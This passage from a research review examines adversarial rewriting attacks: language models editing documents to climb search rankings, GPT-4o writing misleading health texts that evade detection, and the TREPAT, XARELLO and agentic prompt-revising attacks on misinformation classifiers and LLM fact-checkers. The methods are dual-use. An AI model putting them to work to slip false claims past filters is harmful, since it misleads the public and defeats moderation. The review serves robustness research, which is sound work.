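Mordo and colleagues also had the models make a single edit in an older contest between students. Scaled promotion is the number of places a document gains, divided by the most places it could have moved in either direction. A document that climbs from fourth to second among five scores 2/3. Faithfulness is roughly the share of the new sentences that the original document entails.

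| Editor | Scaled promotion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 8 billion parameters, prompted | −0.363 | 0.350 |
| Mistral, 8 billion, trained | 0.266 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion, prompted | 0.296 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion, prompted | −0.119 | 0.666 |
| Llama, 70 billion, prompted | 0.270 | 0.785 |

At equal size, fine-tuning gave better ranks and slightly more faithful text than few-shot prompting. But two of the three larger models matched the fine-tuned Mistral's rank promotion without fine-tuning and stayed much closer to the original text. Mordo and colleagues write that the larger models beat both versions of Mistral on both measures, but this is not true of Qwen's rank promotion. The students' own edits had a faithfulness of 0.788.

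In the recommender experiment, Oh and colleagues prompted a large model and fine-tuned a small one. They attribute the stronger attack to fine-tuning and the smoother text to the larger model. Mordo and colleagues' search experiment fits both explanations, although it measured faithfulness, not fluency. An attacker choosing between training a small model and prompting a much larger one may do better with the larger model, particularly if the rewrite has to stay true to the original.

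A trained attacker also does worse against ranking programs it wasn't trained on. When Mordo and colleagues replaced the ranking program used to train the Mistral model, the model's win rate against mixed rivals fell from 60% to between 27% and 29%. A model trained against a different ranking program had a win rate of between 44% and 58% on unfamiliar programs, so the loss depends a lot on which program is used in training.

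### Few-shot examples in search ranking

Oh and colleagues compared Llama 2 with no examples in the prompt and with several, but didn't test the effect of using more or fewer. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples in attacks on search engines that answer health questions. Their attacker usually writes a new document instead of rewriting an existing one, so the results are more relevant to the effect of examples in a prompt than to rewriting.

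The questions came from two public test collections. The 2020 collection had 22 usable topics, all about COVID-19, and the 2021 collection had 27 on general medicine. Human assessors had marked documents on each topic as helpful or harmful. GPT-4o wrote misleading documents, and four programs ranked them alongside the real ones. Success is the average share of helpful documents that a misleading document outranks.

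With three harmful documents on unrelated topics as examples, GPT-4o wrote texts that outranked about 93% of the helpful ones. Success rose as the number of examples increased from one to five, then levelled off at 94% to 98% on the 2021 topics. PromptAttack also used five examples, and Oh and colleagues used five or ten. If the same pattern holds for their tasks, more examples would probably not have helped much.

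But a prompt with no examples did about as well. When GPT-4o was given only the question and which answer to argue for, its documents outranked up to 99.2% of the helpful ones. For ranking, examples seem to add little to a plain instruction. The recommender experiment came out differently, probably because its examples came from a model trained to raise scores. Bigdeli and colleagues used harmful documents that people had written and that nobody had selected for ranking well.

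They also tested rewriting and paraphrasing existing harmful documents. In many cases the resulting documents outranked fewer than half of the helpful documents, and they often did worse than the harmful originals. A rewriter that has to keep the content of a poorly ranked document has less freedom than one that can write to fit the question.

Bigdeli and colleagues see the main benefit of examples in avoiding detection. They asked GPT-4o to flag adversarial documents and to judge whether each document argued for the intended false answer:

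| Prompt | Topics | Not flagged | Argues the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2020 | Under 50% | Nearly all |
| Examples from unrelated topics | 2020 | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| No examples | 2021 | 83.4% | Nearly all |
| Examples from unrelated topics | 2021 | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Examples on the same question | 2021 | 85.6% | 98.7% |

The documents that escaped detection most often also argued for the false answer least often. A detector has little to flag in a document that doesn't make the false claim, so part of the apparent stealth came from failed attacks. When the examples were on the same question, nearly all the documents made the claim, and their advantage in evading detection over documents written without examples shrank to about 2 points.

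A smaller DeepSeek model gives a fairer comparison, because its documents supported the intended answer about equally often with and without examples. The examples raised the share that escaped detection from 87.6% to 97.9% on the 2020 topics and from 92.6% to 96.5% on the 2021 topics. They therefore seem to make the text harder to detect, though by less than GPT-4o's results suggest. On the 2020 topics, however, only about a third of DeepSeek's documents supported the intended answer with either prompt, so most of those that escaped detection did not support the answer the attacker wanted.

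## Prompted rewrites broken into small edits

The prompted attackers described so far submit each rewrite whole. TREPAT cuts a language model's rewrites into separate edits and applies only as many as it needs to change the victim's label. Przybyła (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, first described the method. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) published a revised version under the same title, with more experiments and a human comparison. The victims are classifiers for four misinformation tasks:

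- **Propaganda.** The classifier reads one sentence from a news article and decides whether it uses a propaganda technique, such as name-calling or flag-waving. The average text has 24 words.
- **Fact checking.** It reads a claim and some passages from Wikipedia, and decides whether the passages support or refute the claim. The average is 41 words.
- **Rumours.** It reads a Twitter thread and decides whether the first post came from an unreliable source. The average is 320 words.
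- **Hyperpartisan news.** It reads an article and decides whether the outlet is politically extreme. The average is 709 words.

Each task has four victim models: a small neural network called a BiLSTM, a fine-tuned BERT, and fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

### From a paraphrase to a list of edits

TREPAT works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences and splits long sentences at commas, dashes and similar marks, because small language models tend to leave things out when they rephrase a long passage.
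2. It prompts a language model for five rephrasings of each fragment.
3. It compares each rephrasing with the original and lists the differences as separate edits.
4. It tries combinations of edits on the victim until the label changes or the queries run out.

The paper illustrates the third step with the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." Gemma rephrased it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." An algorithm that finds the smallest number of changes between two sequences identifies three edits: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". The first two edits each replace more than one word at once, which an attack that swaps single words can't do.

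TREPAT then discards edits that only add or only delete words. These often come from a rephrasing that moved a phrase, and applying only half of the move would lose or repeat content. TREPAT also discards any edit that changes more than two thirds of a fragment or one third of the whole text.

Twenty edits can be combined in more than a million ways, so TREPAT can't try them all. It uses beam search to choose edits, whereas Roth and colleagues used it to choose the tokens of a paraphrase. TREPAT applies each edit to the text, submits the result to the victim, and keeps the five versions that lower the victim's confidence most. It then adds further edits to those five. If the edits run out, it prompts the language model to rephrase the best version so far. The idea for this search came from BeamAttack, a word-level attack that Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024) described in *TextTrojaners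 at CheckThat! 2024*.

The prompts never mention a classifier. The language model writes ordinary paraphrases, much like those in a plain-paraphrase control, and the search supplies everything adversarial about the attack. As with the prompt that Oh and colleagues used, the model has no reason to refuse. But the search needs score feedback on every query, which social media platforms don't usually give. The revised paper presents this requirement as a deliberate choice: a platform can use TREPAT to test its own filter, while an outsider can't use it directly. (Label-only attacks on fact-checking systems do without the scores.)

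Each edit made sense in the sentence it came from but may not fit the original sentence. In one rewrite, a newspaper "quickly – and very quietly – it revised its initial certainty", presumably because the rephrasing had started a new clause with "it". In another, *Hannah and Her Sisters* is "an american 1986 american movie".

### The BODEGA score

TREPAT's experiments use BODEGA, a test framework from Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. It provides the four tasks, the victims and a score for each rewrite:

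BODEGA score = label change × semantic similarity × character similarity

The first factor is 1 if the victim's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The second comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how closely one sentence matches the meaning of another. BODEGA pairs each sentence with its counterpart and averages the results, so the untouched sentences of a long article raise the average. The third factor is

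1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of characters one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

The attack's score is the average over all texts, with failures counted as 0. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion designed the score to avoid a similarity threshold, since nobody knows how many words can be swapped in a news story before it loses credibility. But because the factors are multiplied, an attack that changes twice as many labels at half the character similarity gets the same score.

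In the food-prices example, the full rephrasing has a character similarity of about 0.6, so its BODEGA score can't exceed 0.6 even if the meaning is identical. Changing only "rise of" to "surge in" gives a character similarity of about 0.91. BODEGA includes character similarity to give credit for changes that a reader would hardly see, such as writing "ca||" for "call", but it also penalizes paraphrases for rewording. The framework's first experiments included SCPN, an older program that paraphrases the whole text. Averaged over the four victims, SCPN changed the label of 54% of propaganda sentences but scored only 0.11, with an average character similarity of 0.48.

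The share of labels changed also differs from the attack success rate. In the TREPAT experiments, it covers every test text, including those the victim model had already misclassified, and any change of label counts. If BERT misclassifies a piece of propaganda and a rewrite leads it to correct its label, the rewrite counts as a success. Such cases are probably rare in fact checking, where BERT has an F-score of 0.94 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect), but may be fairly common in propaganda detection, where its F-score is 0.64.

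### Six models and six prompts

Przybyła tested six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, all with the same prompt. In the revised experiments, Gemma 9B did best on propaganda, Llama 3B on fact checking, and Llama 1B on rumours and news. Przybyła writes that each task had a different winner, but the paper's table has Llama 1B first on two. Average scores across the tasks ranged from 0.173 for Gemma 2B to 0.209 for Llama 1B, the smallest of the six.

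In the 2024 version, by contrast, the three largest models did clearly better, and Llama 8B came first on propaganda and news. The ranking of the models evidently depends on details of the method that changed between the versions. Still, a model with 1 billion parameters can compete with one nine times its size, which is surprising because the larger models in the search-ranking contest of Mordo and colleagues stayed much closer to the original text. TREPAT may work with a less capable model because it looks for a few useful phrases and can ignore the rest of a bad paraphrase.

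The final tests used OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, chosen because its developers publish how they made it. With OLMo, six prompts gave these average BODEGA scores:

| Prompt | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | 0.242 | 0.304 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Paraphrase | 0.236 | 0.303 | 0.122 | 0.147 |
| Simplify | 0.240 | 0.291 | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| More formal style | 0.240 | 0.294 | 0.149 | 0.153 |
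| Less formal style | 0.263 | 0.324 | 0.130 | 0.178 |
| Make changes | 0.248 | 0.302 | 0.129 | 0.145 |

Prompts that changed the style gave the best result on every task. The informal prompt did best on texts from newspapers and Wikipedia, and the formal prompt did best on tweets, so moving away from the original style helped. Changing the style improved on the plain request to rephrase by 7% to 9% on the two short tasks, 14% on rumours and 25% on news. Semantic similarity hardly differed between prompts.

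The informal prompt may work because a classifier trained on newspaper prose has encountered little news written in a chatty style. It may also work because asking for a new style produces more varied edits for the search to choose from. The gains are modest compared with those PromptAttack got from five examples on film reviews, and in the 2024 version the formal prompt had worked very slightly better than the informal one for news.

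### Whole rewrites and small edits

The revised paper adds a second variant, TREPAT-simple, which uses the rephrased fragments whole. The version that breaks them into edits is now called TREPAT-full. Both were limited to 50 queries per text, as were the attacks they were compared with. BERT-Attack replaces words with candidates taken from BERT.

The table gives the share of labels changed with BERT as the victim, followed by the average semantic similarity of the successful rewrites:

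| Texts | TREPAT-simple | TREPAT-full | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 56% (0.54) | 39% (0.71) | 35% (0.72) |
| Fact checking | 64% (0.73) | 44% (0.82) | 31% (0.76) |
| Rumours | 17% (0.69) | 14% (0.87) | 5% (0.53) |
| News | 30% (0.90) | 19% (0.94) | 0% |

Whole rewrites change more labels than small edits on all four tasks but keep less of the meaning. The same holds for the other three victim models. The trade-off is steepest on propaganda, where the text is a single sentence and a whole rewrite may replace most of it. On news, similarity is high for both variants because rewriting a fragment or two makes little difference to a 700-word article.

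Which variant is better on propaganda depends on how one combines the two figures. The next table ranks four attacks on the same BERT classifier in four ways. The third column multiplies semantic similarity by the share of labels changed and leaves out character similarity. The last column divides the BODEGA score by the share of labels changed, which gives the average score of a successful rewrite.

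| Attack | Labels changed | Labels changed × semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Average score of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAT-simple | 56% | 0.30 | 0.156 | 0.28 |
| TREPAT-full | 39% | 0.28 | 0.231 | 0.60 |
| BERT-Attack | 35% | 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.67 |
| BeamAttack | 24% | 0.19 | 0.171 | 0.71 |

The order in the last column is the reverse of the order in the first. Whole rewrites score far below BERT-Attack on the full BODEGA score, but above it when character similarity is left out. BODEGA averages semantic similarity over successful rewrites alone, so the products in the third column are approximate only because the published averages are rounded. Multiplying all three averages would be much less accurate. For TREPAT-simple it gives 0.14 instead of the true 0.156, because rewrites that keep more of the meaning also tend to keep more of the characters.

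Someone spreading propaganda has no obvious reason to care about spelling overlap as long as the message survives, which is an argument for leaving character similarity out. The argument for keeping it is that BLEURT makes mistakes, and a text that shares most of its characters with the original is less likely to have lost its meaning. A semantic similarity of 0.54 is also low enough to suggest that many of the whole rewrites lost the original meaning.

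Comparing valid success would settle the matter, but the paper has no human labels for the rewrites from TREPAT-simple. Since the small edits' 39% is about 69% of the whole rewrites' 56%, whole rewrites produce more valid successes if they keep the true label more than about 69% as often as small edits do. For example, if 80% of the small edits were valid, more than about 55% of the whole rewrites would have to be valid.

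### What people made of high-scoring attacks

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of InCrediblAE, a competition that offers a direct test of the score. Six teams attacked BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth about COVID-19, with no limit on queries. The organisers also drew 100 successful rewrites at random from each team's attack on one fact-checking classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. People then judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning.

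| Team | Main method | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | BeamAttack | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |
| OpenFact | Several word-substitution attacks | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Splitting words, lookalike characters | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word substitution | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
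| MMU_NLP | Lookalike characters and word substitution | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |

The two teams with the highest scores kept the meaning least often, while the two with the lowest scores kept it almost every time. People found the meaning intact in 7% of BeamAttack's rewrites and 96% of MMU_NLP's, although BLEURT rated BeamAttack's as closer in meaning. Multiplying the share of labels changed by the share of rewrites that kept their meaning gives valid success rates of about 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz, 50% for SINAI and 11% for OpenFact, which won the competition.

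Fact checking is the hardest case for such a score. Changing 1990 to 1991 makes a different claim, but BLEURT still scores the two sentences as almost the same. In news or propaganda, changing a word more often leaves the message intact. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion read the 20 highest-scoring rewrites that BERT-Attack had produced for each task. They found a serious change of meaning in 5 of the fact-checking texts and 8 of the Twitter threads, but in only 1 of the news articles and none of the propaganda sentences. TREPAT's high BODEGA scores on fact checking therefore need a human check more than its results on news do.

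TurQUaz had also tried attacks with language models, including one that prompted for paraphrases, but none did better than its genetic algorithm. TREPAT was the first attack based on prompted rewriting to do well on BODEGA's tasks.

### Text length and the limit of 50 queries

Przybyła chose the limit of 50 queries because companies that help people manage social media accounts mention daily limits of 10 to 100 posts. BERT-Attack performs much worse on long texts under this limit because, like TextFooler, it starts by testing how much each word affects the victim model's output, which takes one query per word. On a 709-word article, it uses all 50 queries before replacing anything. Without a limit, BERT-Attack changes BERT's label on 96% of news articles, using 648 queries on average.

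BeamAttack also scores 0 on news when limited to 50 queries. In the competition it used about 4,300 queries per article against BERT, and Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that lowering its settings wasn't enough to adapt it to the limit. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, have since extended the attack so that it can delete words or leave them unchanged, which helps it find smaller changes.

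To make the comparison fairer, Przybyła built a faster version of BERT-Attack that skips the first step and chooses words at random. On news, this version changed BERT's label for 11% of articles, compared with 0% for the ordinary version. Against the smaller Gemma, the faster version reached 28%, more than TREPAT-simple's 23% or TREPAT-full's 15%, although its rewrites were less similar to the originals. So a good part of TREPAT's lead over the ordinary BERT-Attack on long texts comes from that attack's slow first step, which a small change to the program removes.

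The paper reports that one of the two TREPAT variants has the best BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and victim. One of the 15 is a tie with BERT-Attack, and the count uses whichever variant scores better in each combination. TREPAT-simple alone beats every non-TREPAT attack in 12 combinations and loses in all four on propaganda. TREPAT-full alone also wins in 12, with one tie and three losses.

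With 50 queries, whole rewrites work better on long texts because each query tests a bigger change. TREPAT-simple scored higher than TREPAT-full on news against all four victims. Rumours are harder for both variants than news, even though the threads are less than half as long. Each post in a thread contains its own hints about the story's credibility, so an attacker has to change many of them.

When Przybyła and colleagues varied the query limit, both variants of TREPAT stayed ahead of the other attacks from 10 to 100 queries. BeamAttack needed about 250 queries to overtake them. Prompted paraphrases thus give an attacker good candidates early, but with enough queries, a thorough search through single words finds more label changes, regardless of how much the meaning changes.

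### Learning the victim beforehand

An attacker can also save queries by training against the victim model before the attack. XARELLO (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024, *Know Thine Enemy*) uses reinforcement learning to choose which token to replace and which of 20 candidates to replace it with. The reward is 1 for changing the victim's label and smaller for moving its confidence in that direction. Like the attackers that Roth and colleagues trained, XARELLO can then apply what it has learned to new texts.

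Against BERT on fact checking, XARELLO changed 99.5% of labels with an average of 7 queries, while BERT-Attack changed 77% with 147. Before training, XARELLO changed 86% with 74 queries. On propaganda, it reached 96% with 30 queries. These tests had no 50-query limit, so the results aren't directly comparable with TREPAT's, but they suggest that training on the victim helps a lot when the texts are short. On news, XARELLO changed only 58% of BERT's labels, compared with BERT-Attack's 97%, because a long article offers about 10,000 possible replacements and XARELLO could try only a few of them during training.

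This saving again excludes the queries used in training. XARELLO went through 3,200 fact-checking texts 20 times, using 5 to 25 queries per text each time, for a total of 320,000 to 1.6 million. It uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-Attack, so it would have to attack between 2,300 and 11,500 texts to offset the training queries. If a platform updated its classifier in the meantime, some of that training would become useless. TREPAT needs no training queries and can attack a victim it has never queried before.

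XARELLO's text is often bad. It replaces pieces of words, which produces non-words such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically" and "vassations" for "vocations". Readers may skim over "hypoclipically" because it begins and ends like the real word.

### Meaning and naturalness

For the human comparison, Przybyła and colleagues paired TREPAT's version of each of 350 texts with a version from the strongest competing attack on that task and victim. Two annotators, who did not know which attack had produced which version, chose the one in each pair that better preserved the meaning and the one that looked more authentic. The instructions described an inauthentic text as one that seems manipulated or fake, so judging authenticity was close to rating suspicion.

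| TREPAT preferred for | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 64% | 66% | 69% | 75% |
| Naturalness | 53% | 40% | 52% | 59% |

The percentages exclude pairs for which neither annotator had a preference. TREPAT preserved meaning better on all four tasks. It also did better on naturalness on three, but the split was close to even on propaganda and rumours. When both annotators had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the naturalness results are weak evidence, especially for rumours and news, which had only 41 and 44 texts.

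The fact-checking examples suggest why BERT-Attack was rated higher for naturalness there and TREPAT higher for preserving meaning. BERT-Attack changed "an american 1986 film" to "an american 1987 film", which reads well but changes the claim. TREPAT's "american 1986 american movie" is clumsy but keeps the date. In another pair, BERT-Attack changed the claim that a film is 8 years old to "1 years old", while TREPAT left the claim alone and altered the evidence. An attack that is free to change facts can keep its sentences natural, so a naturalness rating means little without a rating for meaning.

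BERT-Attack made grammatical errors too. It changed "they know nothing at all about catholicism" to "they knows nothing", while TREPAT, using the informal prompt, wrote that they "don't have a clue about catholicism". Informal rewrites could also go wrong. One replaced the eight legs of Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, with "eight hooves!"

All of these judgements are relative, so a 66% preference shows that TREPAT kept the meaning better than its rival, but both versions could still have changed the true label. The published examples contain the spliced edits typical of TREPAT-full, so the ratings are probably weak evidence about whole rewrites.

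### Softened language

TREPAT's language models often replaced crude, toxic or sensitive language with euphemisms, although its prompts, unlike those of Sultana and colleagues, didn't ask them to remove offensive language. The revised TREPAT paper lists this as an important limitation, because misinformation is full of such language. A polite phrase in an angry post stands out and may change the meaning.

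According to the paper, TREPAT's filter removes most of these paraphrases. But the filter only measures how much of the text an edit changes, so it would remove a rewritten sentence but keep an edit that replaces an insult with a single mild word. This could matter a lot for propaganda, since name-calling is one of the techniques the classifier is supposed to detect. If an edit removes the name-calling and the sentence uses no other technique, the attack's success isn't valid.

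The search makes this more likely because it keeps whichever edits lower the victim's confidence most, and for a propaganda classifier those may well be the ones that remove a charged word. XARELLO shows a similar tendency, although its candidate words come from BERT and not from a chat model trained to be polite. It replaced "injustice" with "work" in one sentence and "his aggressive behaviour" with "his own behaviour" in another.

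## An attacker that revises its own prompt within ten queries

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany and colleagues, April 2026) describes a prompted attacker that sees only the victim's labels, unlike TREPAT, which needs its confidence scores. The attacker may query the victim at most ten times per text. An earlier version of the study, *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), has the same results and some extra detail.

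The victims are fact-checking systems. Each takes a claim of a sentence or two, searches for evidence, compares the claim with what it finds, and labels the claim "true" or "false". A rewrite can lead the search to the wrong documents or make the right ones harder to match with the claim. The attacker sees only the final label, so it can't tell which of these happened.

### The four fact-checkers

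- **ICL** searches Google and passes the results to Qwen2-VL, a model with 72 billion parameters, along with worked examples. (It has no connection with the attacker ATR-ICL.)
- **Verifact** also searches Google, and uses GPT-4o-mini to find and weigh the evidence.
- **Sonar** is a model from the company Perplexity that searches the web as it answers. The study calls this system Perplexity, which is easy to confuse with the measure.
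- **ClaimBuster** dates from 2017 and finds evidence by matching words.

The claims were 500 political statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated. Bethany and colleagues counted "half-true" and better as true, and everything below as false. About 85% of the collection is false, so a program that always answered "false" would be right about that often. Only Sonar did better, getting 86.2% of the claims right. Verifact got 82.4% right, ICL 71.2% and ClaimBuster 61.0%.

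The attack uses only claims that the system labelled correctly, which leaves about 431 for Sonar, 412 for Verifact, 356 for ICL and 305 for ClaimBuster. Most of them were probably false claims that the attacker had to pass off as true. The attacker knows the true label, which is realistic for someone deliberately spreading a falsehood.

### Two agents and four checks

GPT-4o plays both of the attacker's roles, and each attempt has four steps:

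1. The Attacker Agent rewrites the claim according to its current instructions.
2. Four automatic checks test whether the rewrite keeps the meaning and reads well.
3. The fact-checker labels the rewrite.
4. If the rewrite passes every check and the label is wrong, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the Prompt Optimization Agent studies the results and writes new instructions for the next attempt.

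The second agent rewrites the instructions rather than the claim. If a rewrite fools the fact-checker but strays too far from the original, the agent can tell the Attacker Agent to bring that rewrite closer to the original. If the rewrite stays close but the label doesn't change, it can tell the Attacker Agent to make bigger changes. From the sixth attempt, the Attacker Agent also chooses its words more randomly to produce more varied rewrites. Dynamic Deceptor works in much the same way but relies on a single similarity score from 1 to 10.

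The four checks are:

| Requirement | How the program checks it | Passing value |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sentence | Cosine similarity of embeddings from the encoder MPNet | At least 0.61 |
| Similar words | BERTScore F1, computed with the model DeBERTa | At least 0.77 |
| Same central claim | Yes-or-no judgement by GPT-4o | Yes |
| Coherent text | Yes-or-no judgement by GPT-4o-mini | Yes |

The cosine threshold is lower than the 0.8 that Roth and colleagues used, but the two aren't directly comparable because the encoders differ. Bethany and colleagues rescale BERTScore so that unrelated sentences get about 0, which makes their threshold stricter than the same number on the unrescaled score.

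In the published procedure, every attempt uses a query, even if the rewrite fails a check. Querying only with rewrites that pass would save queries, but the attacker would then never learn when an invalid rewrite had changed the label, and such rewrites are useful starting points for the next attempt.

### How well the checks match human judgement

To set the two thresholds, three graduate students judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. They decided whether each rewrite was coherent and whether it made the same core claim as the original. Bethany and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

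κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The students' kappa was 1.0 for coherence but 0.61 for whether a rewrite kept the claim's meaning. If chance agreement had been 50%, a kappa of 0.61 would mean that two students disagreed about 20% of the time.

Bethany and colleagues then chose thresholds that, combined with the GPT-4o checks, blocked every rewrite the students had rejected, along with many they had accepted. But they tested the thresholds on the same 200 pairs they used to set them, so some invalid rewrites of new claims may still pass. The attack makes such mistakes more likely because it keeps trying until a rewrite both passes the checks and fools the fact-checker.

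The abstract of *CAMOUFLAGE* cites human evaluation as proof that the attack preserves meaning, but the 2026 version lists the lack of human judgements on successful rewrites as a limitation. The success rates below therefore count rewrites that no human has confirmed as valid.

### What revising the prompt adds

The table gives success rates for three versions of the attack. The last row has the best result among four older attacks that swap words or characters.

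| Attack | ICL | Verifact | Sonar | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt never revised | 20.11% | 35.92% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| Revised using the latest attempt | 25.00% | 39.56% | 18.14% | 93.05% |
| Revised using all attempts | 30.35% | 40.34% | 19.95% | 97.02% |
| Best older attack | 3.90% | 2.18% | 1.16% | 26.56% |

The first version also gets up to ten attempts, so the difference between the first and third rows comes from revising the prompt. The gain on ICL is about 10 percentage points, which is too large to be down to chance. The gain on Sonar is about 5 points and is less certain. The gains of 4 points on Verifact and 2 on ClaimBuster could easily be chance, especially since each version ran only once and GPT-4o's output varies from run to run. (The published margins of error are also slightly too narrow, because they assume 500 claims per system instead of the 305 to 431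 that the attacker actually faced.)

Bethany and colleagues conclude that revising the prompt helps most against the most robust systems. The result for ClaimBuster, which nearly any rewrite fools, fits this conclusion. But the gain was largest against ICL, even though Sonar was the hardest system to fool.

The attack made 60% to 75% of its successes within the first four attempts. The 2025 version of the study suggests that success could keep rising after ten queries, but the 2026 version gives an expected gain of less than 2 points. An attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, or roughly $1.50 to $2.50 per success on Sonar.

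The 97% success rate against ClaimBuster is less alarming than it looks, because Bethany and colleagues count it as an error when ClaimBuster answers that it doesn't have enough information. Many of these successes may be claims that ClaimBuster failed to match with any evidence, which a platform wouldn't necessarily treat as true. The 2025 version gives an average success rate of 46.92% across all four systems. Without ClaimBuster, the average is 30.2%.

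Bethany and colleagues link a system's vulnerability to how it searches, how closely it ties the search to the verdict, and how accurate it is. Accuracy doesn't explain very well which systems are most vulnerable, since Verifact is more accurate than ICL but easier to fool. With only four systems that differ in several ways, it's hard to say which feature matters.

Some of the successes may also be due to the fact-checkers giving unstable answers. If a system wrongly changed its answer 2% of the time when given the same claim again, then over ten independent attempts it would make at least one error on about 18% of claims (1 − 0.98^10), which is close to the success rate on Sonar. The true error rate may be much lower, but the study has no repeated-query test or plain-paraphrase control to measure it.

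### Why the older attacks did so badly

The older attacks, TextFooler, CLARE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, all need score feedback, which the fact-checkers don't provide. Bethany and colleagues therefore ran them on a surrogate, a RoBERTa classifier trained on an older collection of political statements, then tried the resulting texts on the fact-checkers.

The surrogate was a poor substitute for the victim. It learned from human ratings of statements, whereas Oh and colleagues trained their surrogates to copy the victims' output. It also didn't search for evidence. A synonym that raises RoBERTa's truthfulness score for a statement is unlikely to change what Google returns or how GPT-4o-mini interprets it.

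Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They argue that the version without prompt revision resolves the problem, because it still succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims on the three modern systems. But that version also had direct access to the fact-checkers. Its results show that prompt revision isn't the main reason for the gap, but not how much of the gap is due to rewriting whole sentences and how much to querying the fact-checkers directly.

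The study could have used fairer baselines, such as LBA and HLA, which swap words using only labels and could have attacked the fact-checkers directly. It also leaves out PromptAttack, grouping it with methods that need thousands of steps and don't enforce similarity in meaning, neither of which is true of PromptAttack.

Some evidence suggests that prompted rewriting does well even when the attacker refines its text against a surrogate instead of the target. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o refine its rewrites against a surrogate fact-checker that could search the web, then tested them on three others. The rewrites succeeded on 36.6% of attempts against the surrogate and on 18.8%, 19.5% and 31.4% against the others. Four simpler attacks, which misspelled words or replaced characters, succeeded on between 4.3% and 12.1%.

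A good surrogate therefore preserves much of the attack's strength. The rates aren't directly comparable with those of Bethany and colleagues, because Ou and colleagues relaxed their rules for the final count. For that count, a rewrite only had to avoid contradicting the original, and people checked the doubtful cases.

Ou and colleagues also tested an attacker that ignores meaning during the search and checks it only at the end. The rewrites changed the surrogate's label slightly more often (43.3% of the time instead of 42.1%), but the success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.1% because many rewrites failed the final check. Checking each attempt therefore helps the attacker and makes the results more credible.

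### More predictable but harder to read

In the successful rewrites, perplexity and Flesch Reading Ease both fell sharply, which would usually suggest that the text had become more fluent but harder to read.

| Text | Length in characters | Perplexity | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 103 | 207.17 | 64.40 |
| Rewrites that fooled ICL | 159 | 73.06 | 39.91 |
| Rewrites that fooled Verifact | 155 | 101.34 | 39.58 |
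| Rewrites that fooled Sonar | 148 | 88.84 | 43.28 |
| Rewrites that fooled ClaimBuster | 132 | 110.56 | 43.48 |

On the Flesch scale, this is a change from roughly eighth-grade to college-level reading. Both changes can happen at once because formal phrases are often long and easy to predict. In one original claim, a government "orders" vaccines. In the rewrite, it "has initiated the procurement of" them. The new phrase has many more syllables, but it is common enough in training text that a language model can easily predict the last two words.

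Another published pair shows how much the Flesch score depends on vocabulary. The original, which PolitiFact rated false, is the claim that Fox News "sought the legal 'right to tell lies.'" The rewrite changes "sought" to "pursued" and adds "if considered in some contexts", "reportedly" and "controversial".

| | Words | Syllables | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 10 | 104 |
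| Rewrite | 16 | 27 | 48 |

The longer sentence lowers the score by 7 points and the longer words lower it by 49. Word length probably also has the larger effect on average, though by a smaller margin. If a typical original has one sentence of 18 words and a typical rewrite has one of 26, the extra length lowers the score by about 8 points. The total drop is 21 to 25 points, so longer words would account for most of it.

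Hedging contributes to both changes. Words like "says", "people" and "because" are typical of the originals, while "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" are typical of the rewrites. Many hedges have several syllables, and they often bring an extra clause, but they belong to stock phrases that a language model predicts easily.

Some of the fall in perplexity may have nothing to do with style. The rewrites are 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and Wang and colleagues found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity. The originals also include headlines and fragments with odd capital letters, which are hard to predict for reasons largely unrelated to writing quality.

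### Does difficult language fool the fact-checkers?

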